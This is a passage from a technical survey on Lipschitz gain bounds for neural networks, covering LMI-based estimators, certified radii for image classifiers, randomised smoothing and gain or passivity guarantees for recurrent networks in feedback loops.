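These results support limiting the norms but provide little evidence about the choice of sector. Aquino and colleagues picked the pair of indices because it performed best on the MNIST model, and the training enforces only the norm limits. A small product of norms could explain the improvement without reference to passivity, as with the earlier method of Rahnama and colleagues.

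### Gains that depend on direction

A layerwise method loses less if it passes on more than one number per layer. A single gain γᵢ treats all directions alike. A positive definite matrix X can instead measure the size of a change as ΔᵀXΔ, which gives some directions more weight than others. If every layer satisfies

Δyᵀ Xᵢ Δy ≤ Δuᵀ Xᵢ₋₁ Δu,

the inequalities link up, because the right side for one layer is the left side for the layer before it. Choosing X = γ²I at the network's input and X = I at its output gives an ordinary gain bound of γ.

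In the earlier two-layer example, one layer doubles the first entry and halves the second, and the other does the reverse. The product of their norms is 4. If X is the diagonal matrix with entries ¼ and 4 between the layers and the identity at both ends, both inequalities hold with equality, and the gain bound is 1. The bound still holds with a ReLU between the layers, because a ReLU cannot enlarge any entry and a diagonal X weights each entry separately.

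*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to build convolutional networks with a chosen gain bound. Each layer satisfies an LMI that makes it dissipative for a supply rate of this type. As with BiLipNet, formulas turn free parameters into weights that satisfy the LMIs. The resulting networks can represent more functions than networks whose layers each obey a separate spectral-norm limit.

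Earlier methods with similar guarantees often represent convolutions in the frequency domain, which adds computation every time the network runs. LipKernel sets the filter entries directly, so the trained network consists of standard convolutions and runs orders of magnitude faster than those methods. It also allows overlapping pooling windows, which the simpler argument in the previous section does not cover.

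The matrices at the two ends can express more than a plain gain. With them, a designer can give more weight to output scores for important classes, or to input directions in which disturbances are likely. To make a network incrementally passive, Pauli and colleagues suggest adding μu to the output of a network whose gain is below μ.

### Networks with thousands of layers

The LipSDP matrix is mostly zeros, because only neighbouring layers interact. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to replace the large LMI with an equivalent set of smaller ones. These give the same bound and are faster to solve, particularly for deep networks.

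ECLipsE, a method from 2024, goes through the network one layer at a time. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, describe and extend it. For ReLU activations, the first layer's multipliers Λ₁ give a matrix

M₂ = 2Λ₁ − Λ₁W₁W₁ᵀΛ₁

such that ΔsᵀM₂Δs ≤ |Δu|² for every change Δs that can leave the first layer. This matrix is all that the calculation for the second layer needs to know about the first. Repeating the step leads to a bound for the whole network, at a cost that grows in proportion to depth.

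ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers with a small semidefinite program that also takes the next layer's weights into account. A variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a formula instead. In the worked example, the formula sets both multipliers to ½, so M₂ has rows (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75). This gives (Δs₁ − Δs₂)² ≤ 2Δu², which bounds the gain by √2, or about 1.41. The bound is below the norm product of 2 but above the exact value of 1.

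*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* shows that the norm product and ECLipsE-Fast correspond to particular solutions of the LipSDP inequality, and proposes other closed-form solutions meant to give tighter bounds. The simplest, ECLipsE-SN, multiplies the ECLipsE-Fast choice by a constant between 0 and 2. In the worked example, a constant of 1.3 lowers the bound to 1.24, and the bound approaches 1 as the constant approaches 2. ECLipsE-GC uses sums of matrix entries instead of spectral norms, and ECLipsE-Shift treats the diagonal entries separately.

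The improvements are modest. On four MNIST networks with three layers, ECLipsE-Shift gave the best bounds, between 17.3 and 19.0, which is 3% to 8% below those of ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE-GC was worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of these networks, but it was best on random networks with up to 100 layers of 100 units, with a bound of 67.6 instead of 74.6 at 100 layers. Since all these bounds are valid, it makes sense to compute them all and keep the smallest.

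*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) contains the most recent comparison. It places each network in a feedback loop and uses the estimate of the network's gain to bound the loop's gain, so a smaller bound means a tighter estimate. The networks had 50 units per layer, and the tests ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The table also includes EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an equivalent eigenvalue problem that needs less memory.

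| Method | How it finds the multipliers | Loop bound, 100 layers | Loop bound, 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP-LipSDP | Gradual improvement of all multipliers together | 7.35 | Out of memory |
| ECLipsE | A small semidefinite program for each layer | 7.67 | Over an hour |
| ECLipsE-GC | Formula | 9.47 | 7.61 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | Formula | 14.42 | 9.53 |
| ECLipsE-SN | Formula | 14.74 | 10.61 |

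An LMI for the complete loop, with all neurons in one matrix, gave tighter bounds up to 60 layers but ran out of memory at 80, as did a version split into smaller LMIs. For a network with a few thousand units, EP-LipSDP and ECLipsE are therefore the best choices in this comparison. With 250,000 units, only the formulas finished. The columns are for different random networks, so the lower numbers at 5,000 layers are not evidence that the formulas become more accurate with depth.

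In theory, the computation needed to solve the full LMI grows only polynomially with depth, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* notes, although Xu and Sivaranjani write that it grows exponentially. The difference matters little in practice because memory runs out early.

### What the relaxation loses

The LMI replaces the real network with a larger set of possible changes, a step known as relaxation. The resulting bound is always valid, but it can exceed the true gain.

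One reason the bound can be loose is that the LMI does not contain the biases, so the bound cannot depend on which neurons are active together. The network y = max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) is equal to u and has a gain of 1, but LipSDP returns 2. If both units receive a bias of 1, the network becomes max(u + 1, 0) − max(1 − u, 0), which has a slope of 2 between −1 and 1. The two networks have the same weights, so a method that uses only the weights cannot return a valid bound below 2 for either.

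On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, the LipSDP bounds that Fazlyab and colleagues report were lower than those of the two rival methods and close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. LipSDP can never return a bound below this norm, because the identity function also has slopes between 0 and 1 and turns the network into that product. The experiments therefore show that LipSDP is close to the best possible bound based on weights and slopes alone. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that the LMI is nearly exact because they treat the norm as a lower bound on the true gain as well. For ReLU networks, however, the norm can exceed the true gain, as in the example y = u, where it equals 2, twice the true gain. The true gains of the MNIST networks could therefore be smaller than the reported bounds suggest.

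The other loss comes from adding the neurons' inequalities together, which is weaker than requiring each one separately. The three-unit network used earlier to explain why exact computation is hard,

y = max(2u₁, 0) + max(−u₁ + 2u₂, 0) + max(−u₁ − 2u₂, 0),

has a true gain of √5, or 2.24, and no choice of slopes between 0 and 1 could make it larger. The best multipliers are 2, 4/3 and 4/3, and they give a bound of 4/√3, or 2.31. The LMI is thus about 3% too high, while the norm product, 4.90, is more than twice the true gain. Because computing the exact gain is NP-hard and semidefinite programs take only polynomial time, the LMI cannot be exact for every network unless P = NP.

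Activations outside the slope framework need different inequalities. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) develops them.

### Narrower slopes in a smaller region

Restricting the inputs to a region makes the bound depend on the biases. Hashemi and colleagues first compute, layer by layer, an interval for each neuron that contains every value its input can take in the region. A ReLU whose input is never negative there has Δsᵢ = Δvᵢ, and one whose input is always negative has Δsᵢ = 0. Only the remaining neurons keep the full range of slopes from 0 to 1. For y = max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the first unit is always active and the second never is, so the bound falls from 2 to the correct value of 1.

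For an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 units, the global gain bound was 14.38. For changes of up to 0.059 in each pixel of one image, it was 6.75. The classifier was trained with a method designed to make it robust, so the reduction may differ for ordinary networks.

Xu and Sivaranjani combine local slopes with the layer-by-layer approach of ECLipsE. Their method uses the bound for the layers it has already processed to narrow the slope range of every neuron in the next layer. The paper misprints two constants for leaky ReLU. If the slope for negative inputs is a, then αβ is a and (α + β)/2 is (1 + a)/2, but the paper gives (1 + a)/2 and (1 + a²)/2, respectively.

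In experiments, the method was several orders of magnitude faster than traditional semidefinite programs. As the region around an input shrank, the bound approached the spectral norm of the Jacobian at that input, and no valid bound for a region around the input can be lower than this norm.

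## From a bound on output change to a certified prediction

A bound γ on a network's gain, such as an LMI provides, limits how far the class scores can move when the input changes. A classifier reports the class with the highest score, so its prediction changes only if another class overtakes that one. If "cat" scores 5.00 and "dog" 4.99, a change of 0.01 in each score can reverse the prediction, but if they score 5 and 1, even a change of 1.9 in each cannot. A certificate therefore needs both γ and the margin M, which is the top score's lead over the runner-up.

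### The certified radius

Let k be the top class and j any other class. The difference between their scores is the inner product of the output with a vector that has 1 in position k, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so a perturbation Δu changes the difference by at most √2·|Δy|, and hence by at most √2·γ|Δu|. Class k stays on top as long as this is less than M, that is, if

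|Δu| < M/(√2·γ).

The right side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this result and used it to train image classifiers. For M = 1.2 and γ = 2, the radius is 1.2/(2√2), or about 0.42.

The factor is √2 because, at worst, the top score falls by |Δy|/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount, which narrows the gap between them by √2|Δy|. If γ refers to the maximum norm, both scores can move by the full |Δy|, and the factor is 2. If a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of a single score, its radius is |score|/γ.

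Passivity indices imply a gain bound equal to the upper sector slope b, and they cannot certify a larger radius than that bound does. The map y = bu satisfies the same indices, and its margin can shrink by as much as √2·b per unit of input change.

Knowing the last layer's weights can help more. Suppose that layer is linear, with one row of weights per class, and the layers before it have gain g. Then the difference between scores k and j changes by at most g|wₖ − wⱼ||Δu|, as Tsuzuku and colleagues also point out. For the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), |wₖ − wⱼ| is 0.63, while √2 times the spectral norm of the two-row matrix is 1.90. Using the row difference instead of the spectral norm therefore makes the certified radius three times as large.

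### Only the ratio of margin to gain matters

Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both M and γ by 10, so the radius stays the same. Neither a small γ nor a large margin is evidence of robustness on its own.

*Lipschitz Thinking* compares two classifiers near one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 there, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's gain is at least 103. A network with a gain of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

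Training for certificates therefore has to raise the margin relative to γ. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·γr to every score except the correct one, where r is the radius they want to certify. The loss is then low only if the correct class leads by enough to certify r. If r is too large, the network minimizes the loss by giving every image the same scores, so perturbations can't change its output but it can't tell classes apart.

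### What a radius means in pixels

Papers on certified classifiers usually report CIFAR-10 results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. These radii, about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, are Euclidean lengths of the whole perturbation rather than changes per pixel. The example with M = 1.2 and γ = 2 just reaches the largest of these radii.

Attack tests more often let each pixel value change by up to 8/255. Such a change to a 32 × 32 colour image can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, four times the largest of the three radii. A radius of 36/255 covers an equal change to all 3,072 values only if each moves by less than 0.65/255, which is smaller than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The limit is almost the same for a radius of 1 on a 224 × 224 image, because that image has 49 times as many values.

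### Surviving an attack and holding a certificate

Attack tests can miss harmful perturbations, whereas a certificate rules out all those within its radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that neither robustness nor ease of certification implies the other. The exact distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary is easy to compute but may be tiny. A network trained on adversarial examples may be very hard to fool, even if no one can prove it.

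Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius at least as large as the one in question. At any given radius,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the gap between the certified radius and the smallest successful perturbation for a small network trained in the usual way. The product of its layers' gains was 39.9 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere. That gradient was 1.13 times the largest near each image, and the nearest adversarial example was 1.82 times as far away as this local gradient implied. Together, these factors made the radius about 82 times smaller than the perturbation, mostly because of the product of gains. Even with the exact value of γ, the radius would have been only about half as large as the perturbation.

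### Networks built to have a known gain

Designers can avoid most of this looseness by choosing γ before training. Most designs give every layer a gain of at most 1, so the whole network's gain is also at most 1.

Many of them use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every change. Because these matrices stretch no direction more than another, the product of the layer norms gives a tighter bound on the output change. *Lipschitz Thinking* sorts the methods by where they impose the constraint. A penalty in the loss makes the weight matrices only approximately orthogonal. A formula can also turn free parameters into orthogonal matrices. One example is the Cayley transform (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹, where S is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −S). If S has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the result is a rotation by 90°. Finally, the optimiser can keep the weight matrices orthogonal at each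 update.

Other designs include the activation in the constraint. The residual layer y = u − hWᵀσ(Wu + a) from the discussion of skip connections is one of them. Another is the sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*:

y = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bu + b), where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1.

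To see why the gain is at most 1, let Δv be the change that enters the activations, Δs the change that leaves them, and p = ΨΔs. Each unit satisfies Δsᵢ² ≤ ΔsᵢΔvᵢ. Multiplying these inequalities by the squared entries of Ψ and adding them up gives |p|² ≤ √2·(Bᵀp)·Δu. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

|Δy|² = 2|p|² − 2|Bᵀp|² ≤ 2√2·(Bᵀp)·Δu − 2|Bᵀp|² = |Δu|² − |Δu − √2·Bᵀp|²,

which is never more than |Δu|². The inequality for the units is the two-index condition with δ = 1 and ν = 0. So the proof relies on the passivity of the activations, even though the layer as a whole need not be passive.

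The sandwich condition can give a tighter bound on the gain than separate limits on the weight matrices. For example, let √2·B be the column (1, −1), √2·Aᵀ the row (1, 1), Ψ the identity and b zero. With ReLU, the layer computes the absolute value, max(u, 0) + max(−u, 0) = |u|. The two weight matrices each have norm √2, so multiplying their norms bounds the gain by 2. The layer also satisfies the sandwich condition, which bounds the gain by 1.

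During training, a version of the Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters. With a single unit and a free number t, it gives A = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) and B = −2t/(1 + t²), whose squares always sum to 1. For t = 0.5, A is 0.6 and B is −0.8.

Wang and Manchester prove that stacks of these layers, with a factor √γ at each end, represent exactly the networks for which LipSDP with single-neuron multipliers certifies a gain of γ. Training therefore needs no semidefinite program. In a curve-fitting test with γ = 1, the steepest slope they found was 99.9% of the certified limit, even though the product of the weight matrices' norms reached 65.9. With γ = 10, the steepest slope was 94.0% of the limit for the sandwich network and 64.5% for one with orthogonal layers.

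*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses an optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal. Each update multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, whereas ordinary training adds a correction. Because the rotations are small, a few terms of a power series approximate them well. At the end of each epoch, the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The network combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one pixel in each direction, instead of using convolutions. Its activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. All these steps have a gain of 1 and require little enough computation to be used in networks with billions of parameters.

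Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. This is correct for filters up to about half the width of the image, but not in general. For example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths on an image three pixels wide. The proof derives 1 ≤ N for the number N of nonzero entries, but then uses N = 1. This error doesn't affect the certificates, because shifts do preserve lengths.

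### The best certified accuracies

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracies among recent networks with a known gain. The table compares it with BRONet, a 2025 network with orthogonal convolutions, and LiResNet, an older residual design. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed images. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for the two radii.

| Data | Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
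|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 36/255 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 108/255 | 54.5% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 36/255 | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |
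| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 1 | 14.2% |

The CIFAR-10 models and BRONet's ImageNet model also trained on artificial images from a diffusion model. Extra data of this kind raised the certified accuracy at 36/255 of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%.

LipNeXt's lead depends on the radius and the data set. On ImageNet at radius 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by only half a point, although it has more than twenty times as many parameters. BRONet without artificial images scores 37.6%, which widens the gap. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads LiResNet by 8 points, and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high.

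### Randomised smoothing and adversarial training

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two leading ways of certifying predictions against Euclidean perturbations. One is to build networks with a known gain, and the other is randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class wins with probability p > ½, the certified radius is

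σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8 the radius is again about 0.42.

*Lipschitz Thinking* points out that smoothing also gives a gain bound. After smoothing, the score Φ⁻¹(p) has a gain of at most 1/σ, however sensitive the original network is. The formula is then the single-score rule above applied to Φ⁻¹(p).

This makes smoothing applicable to any network, but the true p is unknown, so the classifier has to estimate it from samples. According to Hu and colleagues, this takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and leaves a chance of a false certificate, typically below 0.1%. A network with a known gain needs one run, and its certificate does not depend on chance.

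Increasing σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image and certifies that the choice stays the same for nearby inputs. On CIFAR-10 this improved certified accuracy by 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, relative to earlier methods that adapt the noise. It takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. Another approach removes the noise with a diffusion model before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports gains of 2.7% and 3.8% at radii 0.75 and 1 from training the classifier to be robust to the denoiser's errors. Most work on networks with a known gain certifies much smaller radii than these.

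Adversarial training gives no certificate but achieves higher accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 such models from the RobustBench leaderboard, which tests them with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.3% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Twenty CIFAR-10 models tested against Euclidean perturbations of length up to 0.5 average 76.4% under attack, about 20 points above LipNeXt's certified accuracy at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255. Some of this gap may be due to perturbations that AutoAttack misses, and some to images that LipNeXt classifies robustly but cannot certify.

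### Does limiting the gain limit accuracy?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) make the best-known objection to certificates of this kind in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. They argue that "representational limitations" may keep Lipschitz-based methods from working on harder problems. Their proof is about ReLU networks whose gain bound is the product of the layer norms. Such a network cannot represent |u| with a bound below 2, although the gain of |u| is 1.

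For one hidden layer, the limit holds because the units active far to the right must contribute a total slope of 1, and those active far to the left a total slope of −1. The magnitudes of all the units' slopes therefore add up to at least 2, and this sum cannot exceed the product of the two layer norms. Huster and colleagues prove the limit for any depth in the maximum norm. They extend it to the Euclidean norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its maximum norm. This is false for the column (1, 1), which has a spectral norm of √2 and a maximum norm of 1. The argument for one hidden layer holds in both norms.

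In their experiments on MNIST, penalising the norm product enlarged the certified radii up to a point, after which a stronger penalty only reduced accuracy. This is a weakness of the norm product, which is only one way to bound the gain. The sandwich layer represents |u| with a bound of 1, and LipNeXt uses the absolute value as its activation. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a proof that residual ReLU networks with a gain of at most 1 can approximate every single-output function with a gain of at most 1 on any bounded region. It is unknown whether the same holds for functions with several outputs.

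Huster and colleagues show that robust classifiers with a small gain exist. If images from different classes are always more than d apart, some function with a gain of 2/d classifies all of them correctly and tolerates any perturbation shorter than d/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image from another class is at least 4.58 away. A radius of 2.29 is therefore possible for these images, which is enough to cover a change of 8/255 in every value. However, the function in the proof memorises the images, and Huster and colleagues expect it to do poorly on new ones.

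In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) reply to the objection. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a gain of 1 that predicts the same labels, so a gain limit cannot restrict which labels a classifier can assign. To illustrate this, they trained a network with a gain of at most 1 on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it reproduced 99.96% of them. Their argument is correct but concerns only accuracy. Because the division also shrinks the margins, the certified radii remain as small as before.

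They attribute the low accuracy of earlier networks to the loss function. Suppose two images from different classes are 1 apart. A single-score network with a gain of 1 can give them scores of at best 0.5 and −0.5. Both labels are then correct, but the usual cross-entropy loss is still 0.47 per image, so training keeps pushing for larger margins when it could be correcting mistakes elsewhere. Multiplying the scores by 10 before computing the loss reduces it to 0.007. This factor, called the temperature, controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Very small temperatures maximise the average certified radius (counting the radii of misclassified images as negative), but the resulting classifier can be barely better than guessing. With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

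Later results suggest that training for a large radius reduces accuracy more than the gain limit itself does. Wang and Manchester found that with a suitable limit, most of the designs they tested were more accurate on clean CIFAR images than an unrestricted network, but accuracy fell when the limit was too tight. In LipNeXt, the same two-billion-parameter architecture has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.

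Network size also matters. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The smaller networks evidently lacked the capacity to fit the task under the constraint.

Adversarial training, which provides no certificate, also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel finds that CIFAR-10 models trained against attacks of 8/255 per value are on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 92.7%, is close to that of the most robust adversarially trained model. On ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches only 57.0%, while adversarially trained models average 73.1% and the best ordinary model reaches 91.0%.

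### What a certified radius does not cover

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a network confidently labels a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will also label every slightly altered copy as a dog. Certified accuracy doesn't count such predictions as correct, but a user who sees only a prediction and its radius can't tell whether the prediction is correct. An image that belongs to none of the classes can also receive a label with a large radius.

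Many harmless changes are far longer than any radius in the table. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 5% of the full range produces a change of length 2.8. Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel black and white squares by one pixel changes every value from one extreme to the other, a change of length 55, although the picture looks the same. Rotating an image or replacing its background can also produce a large change. The network may handle all of these well, but a Euclidean gain bound does not guarantee this. Other kinds of change need another measure of distance. For text classifiers, *Lipschitz Thinking* describes certificates that give the number of edits to the input a prediction can withstand.

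The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) constructs cases in which a certificate is valid for the exact network but fails when the network runs in floating point. Someone who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. To prevent this, Murray calculates how far rounding can shift the scores for any input within the radius and allows for that shift in the certificate.

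Programming errors can do more damage than rounding errors. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a method for training certified networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified, so some of the certificates were false.

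## Recurrent models and networks in feedback loops

An image classifier processes each image separately, but a recurrent model carries a state forward, so one disturbed measurement can affect every later output. If the model also controls a machine, a wrong command moves the machine and changes the next measurement, which feeds the disturbance back into the model. Incremental gain and incremental passivity both extend to such systems, and in a feedback loop passivity can give a bound when the gains alone do not.

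### Adding up over time

For a system with memory, Δu and Δy are whole sequences. In this section, |Δu|² stands for the sum of the squared lengths from the start up to some time T, and Δu·Δy for the sum of the inner products over the same period. A system has an incremental gain of at most γ if

|Δy|² ≤ γ²|Δu|² + d

for every T, and it has indices δ and ν if

Δu·Δy ≥ δ|Δy|² + ν|Δu|² − d.

The number d ≥ 0 depends only on the two starting states and is zero when they are equal. Without it, two runs with the same input but different starting states would violate the gain inequality, because their outputs differ even though Δu is zero. In *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) treat both properties as special cases of one inequality of this form.

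The one-state model xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ, with output yₜ = xₜ, has a gain of 2, with d = 2(Δx₀)². The proof uses 2(Δx)² as the storage. At each step, the supply, 4(Δu)² − (Δy)², exceeds the increase in storage by ½(Δx − 2Δu)², which is never negative. No smaller gain is possible, since a constant disturbance of 0.1 eventually shifts the output by 0.2.

This model is not incrementally passive. If two runs start from the same state and Δu is 1 and then −1, Δy is 0 and then 1, so the products ΔuΔy sum to −1. The one-step delay between input and output causes this. If the output is instead the updated state, yₜ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ, the model is incrementally passive with δ = 0.5.

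### A small gain is not the same as convergence

A model is contracting if any two runs with the same input approach each other exponentially, whatever their starting states. Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues (2026) point out in *BoBDeLaN* that contraction does not measure the response to different inputs. The model xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + kuₜ halves the distance between two runs with the same input at every step for any k, but its gain is 2k. If the input enters as u³, the model is still contracting but has no finite gain.

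A gain bound does not guarantee contraction either. In the model xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ with an output that is always zero, the gain is zero, but two runs with different starting states move apart without limit. A recurrent model needs both properties if the effect of its starting state must fade and its response to disturbances must stay bounded.

### Two tests for a feedback loop

In a negative feedback loop, the first system receives e = r − y₂, where r is an outside signal, and returns y₁. The second system receives y₁ and returns y₂. We assume the loop has a solution for every r, and compare its responses to two signals r when both systems start from the same states each time.

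The incremental small-gain test uses only the two gains. Since Δe = Δr − Δy₂,

|Δy₁| ≤ γ₁|Δe| ≤ γ₁(|Δr| + γ₂|Δy₁|).

If γ₁γ₂ is below 1, the gain from r to y₁ is at most γ₁/(1 − γ₁γ₂). If the product is 1 or more, the test gives no bound.

The passivity test uses the indices of the two systems:

Δe·Δy₁ ≥ δ₁|Δy₁|² + ν₁|Δe|² and Δy₁·Δy₂ ≥ δ₂|Δy₂|² + ν₂|Δy₁|².

Because e + y₂ = r, the left sides add up to Δr·Δy₁. If ν₁ and δ₂ are non-negative, their terms can be dropped, which leaves

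Δr·Δy₁ ≥ (δ₁ + ν₂)|Δy₁|².

The left side is at most |Δr||Δy₁|. So if δ₁ + ν₂ is positive, the gain from r to y₁ is at most

1/(δ₁ + ν₂).

Different starting states add a fixed amount to the bound on |Δy₁|² and leave this gain unchanged.

Suppose the gains are 5 and 3, with δ₁ = 0.2, ν₂ = 0.5 and the other two indices zero. The product of the gains is 15, so the small-gain test fails. Passivity bounds the gain from r to y₁ by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The loop with y₁ = 5e and y₂ = 0.5y₁ reaches this bound, since it gives y₁ = r/0.7. The gain of 3 does not affect the bound on y₁, but it limits the gain from r to the other output to at most 3 × 1.43, or about 4.3.

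The small-gain test fails here because its bound must also hold for loops in which the returning signal reinforces the disturbance. A one-step delay can produce such a loop. If the first system is y₁ = 5e and the second returns three times the previous value of y₁, the gains are still 5 and 3, but every step multiplies a disturbance by −15. The delay changes ν₂ to −3, so the passivity test correctly gives no bound. A digital controller that acts one step late can lose its guarantee this way.

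A moderate shortage of passivity in one system does not cause this harm, because the other system's excess can compensate for it. With δ₁ = 0.2 and ν₂ = −0.1, the bound is 10.

### Force and velocity, voltage and current

Physical systems usually come with a pairing of inputs and outputs, unlike the image classifier, where the pairing of pixels with class scores was arbitrary. For example, the torque a motor applies to a joint is paired with the speed at which that joint turns, and their product is the power delivered.

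A cart of mass m with friction coefficient c is a physical example, with the force F on the cart as input and its velocity v as output. If Δ denotes the difference between two runs in continuous time, the integral of ΔF·Δv equals the increase in ½m(Δv)² plus c times the integral of (Δv)². The cart is therefore incrementally passive with δ = c, and d is the initial value of ½m(Δv)². A controller that brakes with a force kv has ν = k. The loop's gain from outside force to velocity is at most 1/(c + k), which is the speed that a constant force of 1 eventually produces. In the numerical example, δ₁ = 0.2 is the cart's friction and ν₂ = 0.5 is the friction that the controller adds.

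The same calculation works for a leaky capacitor with current as the input and voltage as the output. Conductances take the place of friction.

Passivity depends on what the sensor measures. If it measures the cart's position, passivity is lost, because a quickly alternating force displaces a nearly frictionless cart in the direction opposite to the force. Nonlinear springs are also a problem, because they are the mechanical counterpart of the nonlinear capacitors that Sepulchre and colleagues showed not to be incrementally passive.

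Adding an inner feedback loop can sometimes make a system incrementally passive. *Data-driven nonlinear output regulation via data-enforced incremental passivity* (2025) designs such a loop from recorded data, without a neural network.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay and colleagues' recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has gain or passivity guarantees built in. At each step it finds a hidden vector w by solving

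w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁x + D₁₂u + b),

an equation like the one in Winston and Kolter's equilibrium networks. The next state and the output are then linear functions of x, w and u, plus biases. In the acyclic version, D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, so the network can compute its neurons one after another. RENs include all stable linear systems and all the usual feedforward networks as special cases.

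A linear matrix inequality (LMI) based on the activation's slopes and a quadratic storage function guarantees each property. Earlier methods had to enforce an LMI throughout training. Revay and colleagues instead start from a matrix that satisfies the LMI, built as XᵀX plus a small positive multiple of the identity. This matrix has only positive eigenvalues for any X, so training can adjust X freely, and a formula converts X into the weights.

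The case of one state and no neurons shows how this works. Let XᵀX have diagonal entries p and q and off-diagonal entry f, and ignore the small multiple of the identity. The formula makes the model xₜ₊₁ = axₜ plus input terms, with

a = 2f/(p + q).

If X is invertible, then f² < pq ≤ ((p + q)/2)², so |a| < 1 whatever values its entries take during training. For example, if X has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), then p = 1, q = 5, f = 2 and a = 2/3.

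All RENs built this way are contracting, and Revay and colleagues prove that each has some finite gain. To impose a particular γ, δ or ν, the formula adds another matrix that depends on the chosen value. A gain-limited REN can omit the direct path from the current input to the current output, but a passive REN needs it, for the same reason that the delayed model above was not passive.

Revay and colleagues also warn that some richer multipliers for identical activations are valid for proving that signals stay bounded but not for comparing two runs. The faulty variant of LipSDP used multipliers of this kind to compare runs.

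#### The F-16 experiment

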